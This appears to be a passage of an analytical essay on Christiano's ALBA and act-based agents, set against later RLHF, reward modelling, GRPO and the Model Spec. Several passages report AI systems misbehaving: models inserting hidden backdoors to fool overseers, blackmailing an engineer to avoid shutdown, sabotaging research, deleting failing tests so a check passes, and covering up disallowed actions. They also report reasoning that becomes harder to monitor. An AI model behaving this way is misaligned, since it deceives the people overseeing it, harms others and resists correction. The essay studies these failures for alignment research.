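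Amplification was supposed to provide that advantage, and the Guards in these games didn't have it. A Guard with fifty helpers and a record of the Houdini's computation might do much better. The low figures are evidence against chains of unaided overseers, but much weaker evidence against ALBA. They are also projections, since Engels and colleagues played only single steps and assumed the steps were independent. The Houdinis were following instructions to cheat, and may be quite different from models that have learned to cheat in training.

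The games differ in which side gains more from intelligence. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis gained more than stronger Guards, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no better hidden.

Debate can also decompose a question for a weak judge, since the debaters can narrow their dispute to one step that the judge can check. But a dishonest debater may give a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when recursive debates remain sound despite such arguments.

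### Better labels and longer reasoning

By 2026 researchers had become much better at training capable models with weak supervision. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small extra network to estimate the probability that a weak teacher's answer is correct, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes the answer. They train the student only on the answers with the highest estimates.

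In one experiment, the teacher got 43.1 percent of general knowledge questions right, and a much larger student got 73.8 percent before training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's answers raised the student's score to 74.7 percent. Training on the trusted answers raised it to 80.9 percent, almost as high as the 81.2 percent it reached when trained on correct answers. Across eight such pairings, training on trusted answers worked about as well as training on correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that the gains build up when each trained student becomes the next teacher.

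This is probably the most successful version of the bootstrapping chain so far, at least for ability. But the extra network has to practise on questions with known answers, and there is no answer key for whether an agent was really trying to do what its user wanted. The network transferred well from one multiple-choice test to another, but less well from multiple-choice questions to a different kind of task, such as chess puzzles.

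Distillation has also become ordinary practice, because developers now have models that reason at length before they answer. A model usually does better when it thinks for longer, so its long reasoning can be used to train a faster model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and the small models became much better at mathematics. But they learned to copy R1's long reasoning, whereas ALBA's A(2) was supposed to reach in one step the rating that B(1) reached in 50.

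Self-distillation, the subject of *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), is closer to Christiano's idea. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information, such as feedback on a failed attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's performance without it.

However, much of this work is on mathematics and programming, where developers can check the final answer and throw out wrong solutions. That makes it more like AlphaGo Zero than ALBA, which was meant for tasks where nobody can check the answer.

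### Do good intentions survive the rounds?

A commenter under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making the distillation step safe looked like the hardest challenge in Christiano's approach. The experiments on puzzles, books and weak labels provide little evidence about this, because they measured how good the answers were, while the ALBA induction requires each new agent to inherit its predecessor's intentions. A student could match its teacher's accuracy on a test and still behave quite differently in a situation the test didn't cover.

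Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closer to testing inheritance. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave a language model a trait, trained a new model on its outputs, then another on that model's outputs, and so on. The seven traits included flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and "misalignment", for instance advising someone to put an entire work bonus into one technology startup. Another model scored each generation's answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait.

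When each generation started again from the original model and learned only from its predecessor's text, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. In 270 trials with free-form documents, only 12 met the team's definition of growth. Small changes could reverse the result, as when superstitious optimism grew after the team used 24 examples to create it but fell almost to zero within six rounds after they used 26. Where a trait did grow, the answers usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

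When the team instead kept training the same model, teaching it each time to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original, optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Starting afresh each round mostly prevented this. If the pattern holds more widely, it favours ALBA's separate agents over the merged version of IDA, in which one agent keeps training on a signal it helps to produce. But the models in this study had no overseer that could think for longer or reject a bad answer, and they didn't become more capable from round to round.

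Roe and colleagues find it reassuring that traits tend to persist or fade, since most of the traits they care about are harmful. But fading would also be a failure for ALBA, because the scheme needs the agent's motivation to help its user to stay at full strength through every round. In many of these runs, a trait the team had deliberately trained into the first model was nearly gone a few generations later.

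## Which assumptions about learning human judgment came true?

The experiments on language began with models that had already learned a lot about how people judge text. Christiano had no such models in 2014, so he had to make assumptions about how a machine would learn what people approve of. Some of these assumptions now read like a description of how companies train chatbots, though he often made clear that he wasn't forecasting.

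### What counts as anticipating something?

When a later development matches something in Christiano's posts, the passage may be any of these:

- A stated prediction is a claim about what future systems will be like, or about what will work. It can turn out false.
- A working assumption is something that a design needs. The author takes it as given to see what follows, and may even think it unlikely.
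- A convenient feature of a toy model is there to keep an example simple.

An author anticipated a development only if they stated a prediction that would have been wrong had it not happened. Christiano never said that a machine would learn to put probabilities on English sentences, so he did not anticipate it in this sense.

When a working assumption comes true, the design that needs it becomes more relevant, but this doesn't show that its author had foresight. Christiano worked through an easy case, a hard case and a harder one, and anyone who does that is likely to describe something close to what later happens.

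### Learning approval from examples

The harder case in *Approval directed agents* involves a machine that can only learn from labelled examples. It is given pairs f(x) = y and predicts f(x) for a new x. At each time T, Arthur, the agent, uses the machine to predict what Arthur's sensors will show and approval_T(a), the approval that action a would get. Arthur then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh, the overseer, can later enter an approval value for any action at any past time, and Arthur updates its model.

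Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power and maximises its future reward. A clever AIXI would work out that its reward is whatever Hugh types in, and would have a reason to influence what he types. Arthur would also work out that approval is whatever Hugh types in, but would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it only predicts them.

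Christiano felt "less comfortable" with learning from examples than with his other cases, and wouldn't have wanted to use the method where the stakes were high. He still called it promising and was cautiously optimistic that people could define approval this way. He was more confident about small components. He had recently written a function that used a rough rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred, trained a model to predict his choice, and set it up to request more labels when needed. For jobs like this, he thought approval might already be easier to build in than a goal.

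In 2017 he helped to test the idea himself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A reward model learned to give each clip a score R so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If clip A scores 1 point more than clip B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from around 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. This was early evidence that an agent could learn from the sparse judgments ALBA needed.

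The 2017 agent was only partly act-based, however. It learned what people approved of, but used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize predicted reward over many steps.

OpenAI then applied reward models to language, first in small experiments on style and summaries and then in InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt, and a reward model was trained on their rankings. It predicted the contractors' choices about 72 percent of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. It was still right about 70 percent of the time for contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. On ordinary prompts, it therefore predicted a contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have.

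Christiano had worried that data about approval would be scarce, and it was. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, whereas GPT-3 had learned from roughly 300 billion tokens of text. But the shortage mattered less than he feared because pretraining had taught the model most of what it needed to understand a good reply, which he had not predicted.

Reward models also leave out how much is at stake, which Christiano had considered important. His bridge example showed that an overseer should rate a disaster far below a small inconvenience. When a reward model learns from comparisons, the gap between two replies' scores reflects how often people prefer one to the other. If 99 people in 100 prefer the same reply, the gap is ln(99), or about 4.6, whether they are choosing a slightly clearer explanation or choosing harmless medical advice over deadly advice.

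Hugh was also one person, whereas a reward model usually combines the judgments of many. If 60 percent of raters like short replies and 40 percent like long ones, a single reward model will score short replies higher, even for the 40 percent. *RMGAP* (2026) measures how well reward models handle such differences in preference.

Developers don't always train a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper from Stanford, starts from the usual training goal, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from an earlier model π₀. The best possible policy π for this goal satisfies

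r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, β sets how strongly training holds the model back, and C(x) is the same for every reply to that prompt. Subtracting the scores of two replies removes C(x), so developers can train the language model directly on people's comparisons. The approval function is then implicit in the model's own probabilities.

In 2026 many reward models, called "generative", write out an evaluation before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026) turns their rankings into rewards for reinforcement learning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for supervising the evaluation process as well as the verdict, which is close to what Christiano wanted when he proposed that Hugh approve of an agent's internal steps. These models are difficult to correct, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cites work by Lamparth and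 colleagues on how removing one bias from a reward can redirect the pressure of training elsewhere.

Overall, Christiano did anticipate that machines could learn approval from examples, although he then spent years helping to make it happen.

### Asking a machine what Hugh would say

Language models that judge other models' replies look even more like the easy case in the 2014 post. There, Arthur uses the black box that puts probabilities on English sentences. For each action, Arthur uses it to estimate Hugh's expected answer to the question "on a scale from 0 to 1, how good is the action a?", supposing that Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to answer. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected answer.

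Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) does something similar. A language model picks which of two replies better fits a written principle, and its probabilities for answering "A" and "B" become the labels that train a reward model. Other developers have the model score a reply instead. If the model gives a 10 percent probability to a score of 3, 60 percent to 4 and 30 percent to 5, the expected score is 4.2, much as Arthur would calculate it.

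Christiano, however, described this as a convenient feature of a toy model. He wanted to set aside what a sophisticated AI would look like, "since I obviously don't know", so he supposed that a black box had done all the hard work. He actually expected machines to share "some but not all of our concepts, with varying degrees of robustness".

That forecast has held up rather well. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot replies more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same year, Wang and colleagues showed that the order of the replies could sway a model acting as judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make a weaker chatbot, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by changing the order. A judge that understands most questions but favors answers in a certain position shares some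 of our concepts, though not very robustly.

Today's judges also differ from the black box in what they estimate. The black box gives the probability that a sentence is true, while a pretrained language model gives the probability that certain words come next. People often write false things, so a likely sentence may not be true. Developers also usually ask which reply is better, and seldom what a particular person would conclude after several hours of thought. Answers about what Hugh would conclude on reflection are harder to check, because nobody has a large collection of such conclusions to compare them with.

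A chatbot also can't consider every action, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. Developers either sample a few replies and keep the one with the best score, or train the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

One practical advantage Christiano saw in the easy case was that, to replace Hugh with a better overseer, "all you have to do is specify the replacement in natural language". Developers now do this whenever they rewrite a judge's instructions, although telling a judge to be wiser doesn't necessarily make it so.

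### One reply, one rating

Christiano's approval rule tells the agent to "take the action with the highest expected rating", and says nothing about ratings it might get later. ALBA made this into a training method in which every episode lasts one step. Companies trained early chat models in much the same way. In InstructGPT's training, the model receives a prompt x and writes a reply y, the reward model scores the whole reply, and the episode ends. Training increases

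E[r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The formula doesn't include the user's next message. If a reply makes Dana more trusting, so that she gives higher ratings tomorrow, the model earns nothing extra for it. If the reply flatters her and she rates it highly at once, the model does earn more.

Christiano hadn't predicted that companies would train models on single replies. He chose single-step episodes to make ALBA safer, on the working assumption that learning algorithms would treat episodes separately. That assumption fitted the companies' practice, but they probably adopted single-reply training largely because people find it easy to compare two replies, which had little to do with his argument.

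The match is also inexact because a reply is a series of small actions. A model produces it one token at a time, so a 500-token reply involves 500 choices, and the reward arrives only at the end. Training can therefore favour a plan that unfolds within the reply. For example, the model might put a doubtful premise in the opening paragraph because it makes the conclusion more convincing. Someone rating the whole reply may notice the premise, but nobody has approved of it separately.

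How much this matters depends on what a reply can do. A reader can check an explanation of tax law before acting on it. If the reply is an hour of work in which a model sends emails and runs programs, much of the harm could happen before anyone rates the work. Christiano imagined his single step as small, which is partly why it protected people.

### Can a learner predict people who plan?

All three act-based designs require a machine that can predict people, and people make plans. In 2016 several researchers argued about whether developers could build such a machine without first understanding planning.

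The discussion began when Jessica Taylor posted notes on a conversation with Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Taylor preferred agents whose goals depend on short-term predictions about people, because developers can test a prediction against what happens but have no similar way to test whether a machine has the right concept of, say, a paperclip. Soares agreed that this was an advantage and, according to Taylor, thought that predictions of humans would probably be the best basis for specifying the goals of the first powerful general AI systems.

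But he argued that a machine that predicts a person who plans must itself do something like planning, or "consequentialist reasoning", which means choosing steps for their expected results. He thought developers would probably have to understand this kind of reasoning to build the predictor at all. He also worried that if the predictor simulated planners in enough detail, they might try to break out of the simulation.

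In *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, which preserves his side of the debate, Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the Future of Life Institute's paper on research priorities, points out that people expect to build machines that predict many kinds of systems without first understanding each kind. He then asks about planners, "Why are consequentialists different?"

Christiano answered by setting out Soares's side as he understood it:

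1. People solve hard problems partly by deciding what to think about, and this involves something like planning.
2. Some prediction tasks may not need it. Christiano mentioned a suggestion that developers can directly train anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.
3. Predicting an intelligent agent is different, because the agent might be working on any hard problem at all.
4. A proposal that "just" needs a good predictor of people may therefore be as hard and as dangerous as building a general AI.
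5. If developers don't build the planning in deliberately, it will probably appear anyway, in a form that nobody understands.

Christiano thought this was "mostly right". He expected that developers would train fairly simple models to control other computing machinery, and that the results would plan in this sense. But he disagreed with Soares and Yudkowsky, who wanted a better theory of rational choice, about what researchers should do next. He thought an agent that defers to people could start with a poor theory and let them correct it. He also thought researchers should first try to align the learning methods they already had.

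Taylor then expanded on Soares's reasoning. A predictor could in theory simulate a person's whole brain, but that would take far too much computation, so it would more likely work out what the person wants and make its own plan to get it. Dewey replied that a rough model of his thinking, far simpler than his brain, could predict most of what he did. He thought a machine wouldn't need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need "weather faculties to predict weather".

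Taylor answered with the example of a hard mathematics question. To predict her answer, a machine may have to break the question into parts, and it will waste most of its effort if it picks unhelpful ones. She thought this was clear for tasks that take a person two weeks, but less clear for tasks that take a minute. She believed ordinary neural networks couldn't choose what to work on, but perhaps a neural Turing machine, a network with a memory it can read and write, could.

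Taylor accepted that a machine could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding how. She said the more controversial question was whether developers need that understanding to make the predictor safe. Dewey asked whether a safe predictor differed from an accurate one. Taylor replied that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but one that was "somewhat accurate but not very accurate could be unsafe".

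The danger comes from how the errors are distributed. Suppose a predictor plans superbly but misreads what people want in 1 case out of 200. It will look excellent in tests, but when it errs it will produce a very good plan for the wrong goal, which is harder to spot than a muddled plan. Taylor's most extreme example was a predictor with its own goals, which predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction would serve those goals. She wasn't fully convinced by the argument and was trying to state it as strongly as she could. Christiano thought one worry in the argument, that a predictor might learn a bad decision theory, was quite mild, because a similar predictor with a better theory would make better predictions and training would favour it.

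Dewey's claim about what machines could learn came true. Developers trained language models to predict text without building in a planner, and the models learned to continue arguments, strategies and plans. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often picked a rhyming word before starting the second line. When they changed the model's internal representation of that word, it wrote a different line that led to the new word. The answer to Taylor's doubt about ordinary networks turned out to be that a language model can write down a thought and read it back, so each thought helps determine the next.

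Dewey, not Christiano, explicitly predicted this. Christiano deserves credit for predicting that planning would appear inside trained systems without anyone designing it. Taylor's distinction between an accurate predictor and a nearly accurate one still matters, because today's models predict people well but not perfectly.

### Knowing that people object to harm

Christiano's robustness argument began with the claim that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't want to die. Unlike the black box, this was an explicit prediction about what machines would learn easily.

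He seems to have made a broader version of it in an Arbital comment about an AI told to paint all the cars pink. The AI would treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. A person would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the stated aim was for "the agent to learn that big side effects should be avoided". The comment added that the other side in the debate didn't expect this to be easy to learn.

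Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argued in 2023 that learning human judgment had turned out to be fairly easy. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, he wrote that people at MIRI had long thought it would be hard to specify a function that measures how good an outcome is by human standards. By 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get an opinion in plain English that was roughly as good as an ordinary person's. Barnett thought this meant that an important part of the alignment problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers should say so.

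Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to know what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to *act* on those values. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that understanding to defraud them.

Barnett had tried to answer this reply in advance. He claimed that developers now had a usable description of human values outside the agent, which they could inspect and use as a training target. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them. His argument seems fair as a point about specifying values, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on such a target will adopt it, and trained values can fail to carry over to new situations. A judge that is right about ordinary outcomes may also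 be wrong about the strange ones that a powerful search would find, which was Carey's worry about approval.

The distinction between knowing and acting matters less for Christiano's original design than for chatbots. Arthur chooses the action he predicts Hugh would rate highest, so he rejects a plan if he knows Hugh would object to it. Most developers instead use predicted ratings to train a chatbot and then let it act without checking those ratings, so it could know that a user would object and go ahead anyway. An agent would avoid this problem if it consulted its predictions before every action, the predictions were honest, and nothing else inside the agent influenced the choice.

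GPT-4 is also a poor test of Christiano's claim, because its understanding of people isn't vague. Cruder models are a better test. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues tested the language models of the time on everyday moral judgments and found their ability promising but incomplete. So a fairly crude learner can recognize that people object to obvious harm, as Christiano predicted, but recognizing subtler objections, such as those to a one-sided summary, takes a much better learner.

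### How act-based is OpenAI's Model Spec?

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Under the revised spec, models should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, and should also use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend.

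This is quite close to a narrow value learner. A model that follows the Spec should remind Dana of the public holiday she forgot when she asked for Tuesday. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Christiano expected much the same of Arthur in unforeseen situations.

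Dana isn't the only overseer, however. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Dai had raised this point about Christiano's agents in 2019. The Spec also asks models to minimise harm and to consider the circumstances of anyone their work affects, including people who give no instructions. Suppose Dana wants to explain a delay by telling the whole team about a colleague's illness. An agent that served only her considered preferences would send the message if she would still approve of it on reflection. A model that follows the Spec would have a reason to object on the colleague's behalf.

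The Spec also relies more on the model's own forecasts. OpenAI wants models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. If a model can foresee a harm that Hugh would miss even after long study, the Spec gives it a reason to avoid the harm, but Christiano's approval rule doesn't.

The new version of the Model Spec also adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or shut down a model, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Christiano originally hoped that such cooperation would follow from what users want, but later thought designers might want to enforce it in every case. The new principle is closer to his later view.

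The Spec already resembled an act-based agent before October. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the two versions similar in both philosophy and practice. The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles, as 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

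## Which assumptions did large pretrained models overturn?

OpenAI teaches the Model Spec's principles to models that can already write software and argue about ethics. Christiano had instead expected ability and approval to grow together. The first agent, A(1), would be small enough for a person to judge, and each later agent would be slightly more capable, with an overseer already stronger than it was. In 2014, *Approval directed agents* had described much the same plan, which was to start with simple agents and simple overseers and then "scale up the overseer and the agent in parallel".

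Pretraining reverses this order. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, after which it could translate, summarise and imitate many kinds of writing. Contractors ranked its replies only later, so it learned these skills without anyone approving or disapproving of its output.

### The base case

ALBA's induction starts with the step from B(0), the human, to A(1). The oversight lemma applies to this step only if the human is more capable than A(1) wherever A(1) might cheat. That condition is easy to meet if A(1) starts as an untrained network with a low limit on capacity, because it will have learned little except from tasks that a person can check in a minute or two.

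A pretrained A(1) fails the condition immediately because, although it may be worse than its overseer at many things, it is far better at others, such as recalling text. Christiano worried about an agent that submits a disguised copy of a published story. A language model could do this in the first round, since it may have memorized thousands of stories that its human overseer has never read.

Pretraining also gives the agent habits that no overseer chose. Anthropic had put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude 4's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had carried over from other training, or whether the safety training had gaps. They now think gaps were largely responsible,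 because nearly all of that training used ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model was using tools and acting by itself. They believe that it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI character in such a story might. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Christiano has a related worry about training data. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post about his return to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, he notes that the data contains many examples of agents pursuing ambitious long-term goals. He thinks this makes a model more likely to drift into such goals during later training.

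A defender of ALBA could answer that the scheme never depended on how developers trained the first agent. The 2014 post supports this reading, since it says the process requires only that simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise appropriate improvements. The induction likewise needs an agent aligned at some capacity, wherever that agent came from. Developers could take a pretrained model, make it trustworthy by some other method, and then amplify it. OpenAI's experiments on books and on weak supervisors both used pretrained models. If such models are close to pure imitation learners, they might be a safer starting point than a small network trained on rewards.

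This answer is logically sound, but A(1) was supposed to be the one agent in the chain that a person could check directly. Developers would now have to show, without help from the induction, that a system with extensive knowledge tries to do what people want on every input. They could restore the gradual increase in capacity by pretraining models of several sizes and supervising the smallest first, but every model in the series would still have tendencies from pretraining that its predecessor had never evaluated.

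Pretraining also resembles the black-box search through possible agents that Christiano had thought unlikely to produce a whole agent. Pretraining instead adjusts a single network by gradient descent, but it too produces a whole agent whose internal workings nobody designed. Christiano now describes a modern language model as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Pretraining has greatly reduced only one of his 2014 concerns about black-box search, the scarcity of approval data.

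### What happened to the scarce labels

Christiano worried less about the shortage of approval data outside black-box search. *Approval directed agents* calls the shortage "a typical AI problem" that typical techniques can address. It became more pressing in ALBA, which is practical only if overseers judge a small share of cases, so he relied on semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

The argument for it is that most of what an agent must learn has nothing to do with its overseer. To rate summaries, it must learn how sentences work, how reports are organised and when one statement contradicts another. It can learn these things from examples without rewards, and needs rewards only to learn what the overseer cares about.

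Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 10 million cases to learn about the world but only 50,000 to learn the overseer's standards. If it learns only from rewards, the overseer has to judge roughly all 10 million cases. If it also learns from unrewarded cases, the overseer has to judge only about 50,000, or one in 200. At 50 calls per judgment, this reduces oversight from 500 million calls to 2.5 million.

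Pretraining achieved much of the saving by having a model learn about language and the world from unlabelled text, and then having people show it which of its abilities they want it to use.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 prompts with sample replies to copy, and trained its reward model on 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Four replies give 6 pairwise comparisons and nine give 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. That is a lot of work for 40 people, but very little data compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so training on these labels improved instruction following more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

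In Christiano's ALBA, most actions receive no reward, and the real overseer provides the reward for the rest. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning rewards every practice reply, but the reward comes from a reward model that may be wrong. This difference matters for safety. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained heavily against a smaller reward model and used a larger one to stand in for people's true preferences. As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell. Fresh judgments from a real overseer would help to catch this.

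Christiano seems to have been right that a learner needs few labels once it knows enough about the world, though he expected it to gain that knowledge while working on its task. Even a few labels can take a lot of time to produce when the tasks are long. A contractor can rank four short replies in a few minutes, but may need a day to decide whether an agent has redesigned a database well.

### Copying first, rewards later

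Christiano had thought that imitation might become less important as systems improved, but for several years it seemed to become more important. Training models to predict human text, which is imitation on a very large scale, produced the most broadly capable systems yet built, and reinforcement learning mostly made them more helpful.

This began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published its method for R1 the following January. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it skipped the worked examples and trained a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding correct answers in the right format. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent.

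DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same push, including any that were pointless or that reached the answer by a bad route.

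If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. An untrained network would practically always fail a competition problem, so it would never start learning. The reinforcement learning therefore depends on imitation, which hasn't faded in the way Christiano thought it might. Developers have added to it, as he also suggested.

### Why rewarding the result is different

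Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. One attempt takes 200 steps and fixes the fault. Another deletes the failing test at step 14 and finishes early. If the reward is 1 whenever the remaining tests pass, both attempts receive that reward, and training makes the deletion more likely.

An act-based agent would ask at step 14 whether Dana would approve of deleting the test, and she would not. Training on outcomes instead raises

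J(π) = E_π[z],

where z is 1 if the final result passes the check and 0 otherwise. This is the goal-directed formula with a very simple utility function. A model that developers train this way need not have passing the check as its own goal, but training favours whatever steps lead there. ALBA's one-step episodes were meant to prevent exactly this.

Developers have also tried rewarding individual steps. In 2023 OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps in mathematical solutions. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards while developing R1 but gave them up, partly because it was hard to define a step and partly because the model learned to exploit the reward model. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one takes little compute and is much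 harder to exploit.

GRPO works with any source of reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a training run in which a language model checks each answer against a constitution, a written statement of how the trained model should behave. The 60-step run mixes questions about the constitution with mathematics, programming and ordinary chat. Using another model's judgment as the reward makes this run much closer to ALBA, although the judging model evaluates whole answers.

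Some of the behaviour that act-based training was supposed to avoid has appeared in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. That account does not establish that outcome rewards caused these incidents, but Christiano thinks training can produce such behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, he warns that if developers penalise the bad behaviour they observe, they may get models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty.

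He also describes current systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal", and thinks they would take over only if it helped with the immediate task. He had hoped for a different kind of short-term focus. An act-based agent would focus on the near future because it is trying to do what its user wants done next, whereas these systems do so because their tasks end soon. A system can have that focus without trying to do what its user wants.

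ALBA doesn't depend on imitation learning fading, since it can use whatever learning algorithm works best, but its rewards must come from the overseer's judgment. In mathematics and programming, developers have found that rewarding outcomes is cheaper and produces large gains in ability. Christiano wanted an aligned system to be nearly as efficient as its unaligned rival, so an ALBA agent would have to nearly match a competitor trained on outcomes while giving up rewards for results its overseer couldn't foresee. MONA also gives up these rewards, and nobody has measured how much performance this would lose at this scale.

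### Reasoning in ordinary language

Christiano also expected amplification to need a specially designed environment, his annotated functional programming. Modern models mostly work through a problem in ordinary sentences instead, and each sentence becomes part of the input for the next.

Written reasoning keeps some of what Christiano wanted, because the working memory is outside the network and people can read it. The reasoning starts out readable because pretraining has taught the model to write as people do, but a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep it readable, much as Christiano had warned about internal memory. The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, the reasoning became easier to follow and performance fell slightly.

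Two of ALBA's protections have disappeared, however. Its agents would see only a short message at a time, as a defence against trickery, whereas a language model usually reads its whole input at once. ALBA's overseers could also judge each command separately, but outcome training rewards a whole chain of reasoning based on its final answer.

Models may also come to rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In ALBA's terms, A(n) can now do in one step some of the work that used to take B(n) many steps. ALBA was meant to move work inside the network in this way, but only after an overseer with access to a record of the new agent's computation had judged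 that agent. Anthropic's interpretability team is now trying to produce something like that record by inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

The scheme needs steps that an overseer can follow, but these don't have to come from Christiano's programming environment. Ordinary language provides them only as long as the important reasoning appears in it.

### Does trained judgment carry over?

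ALBA's oversight lemma assumes that if an overseer rewards an agent for serving people, the agent will learn to serve them on every input. Christiano knew that this could fail, and he intended his red teams and reliability work to help prevent it. Developers can now observe how well large models generalize from their training to new inputs, and the results are mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training the model on examples of the right behaviour in situations much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't do so. Misbehaviour across three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

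The reasons turned out to matter more than the actions. The team generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and defer to people on final decisions. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the more thoughtful answers. The results were as follows:

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
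| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

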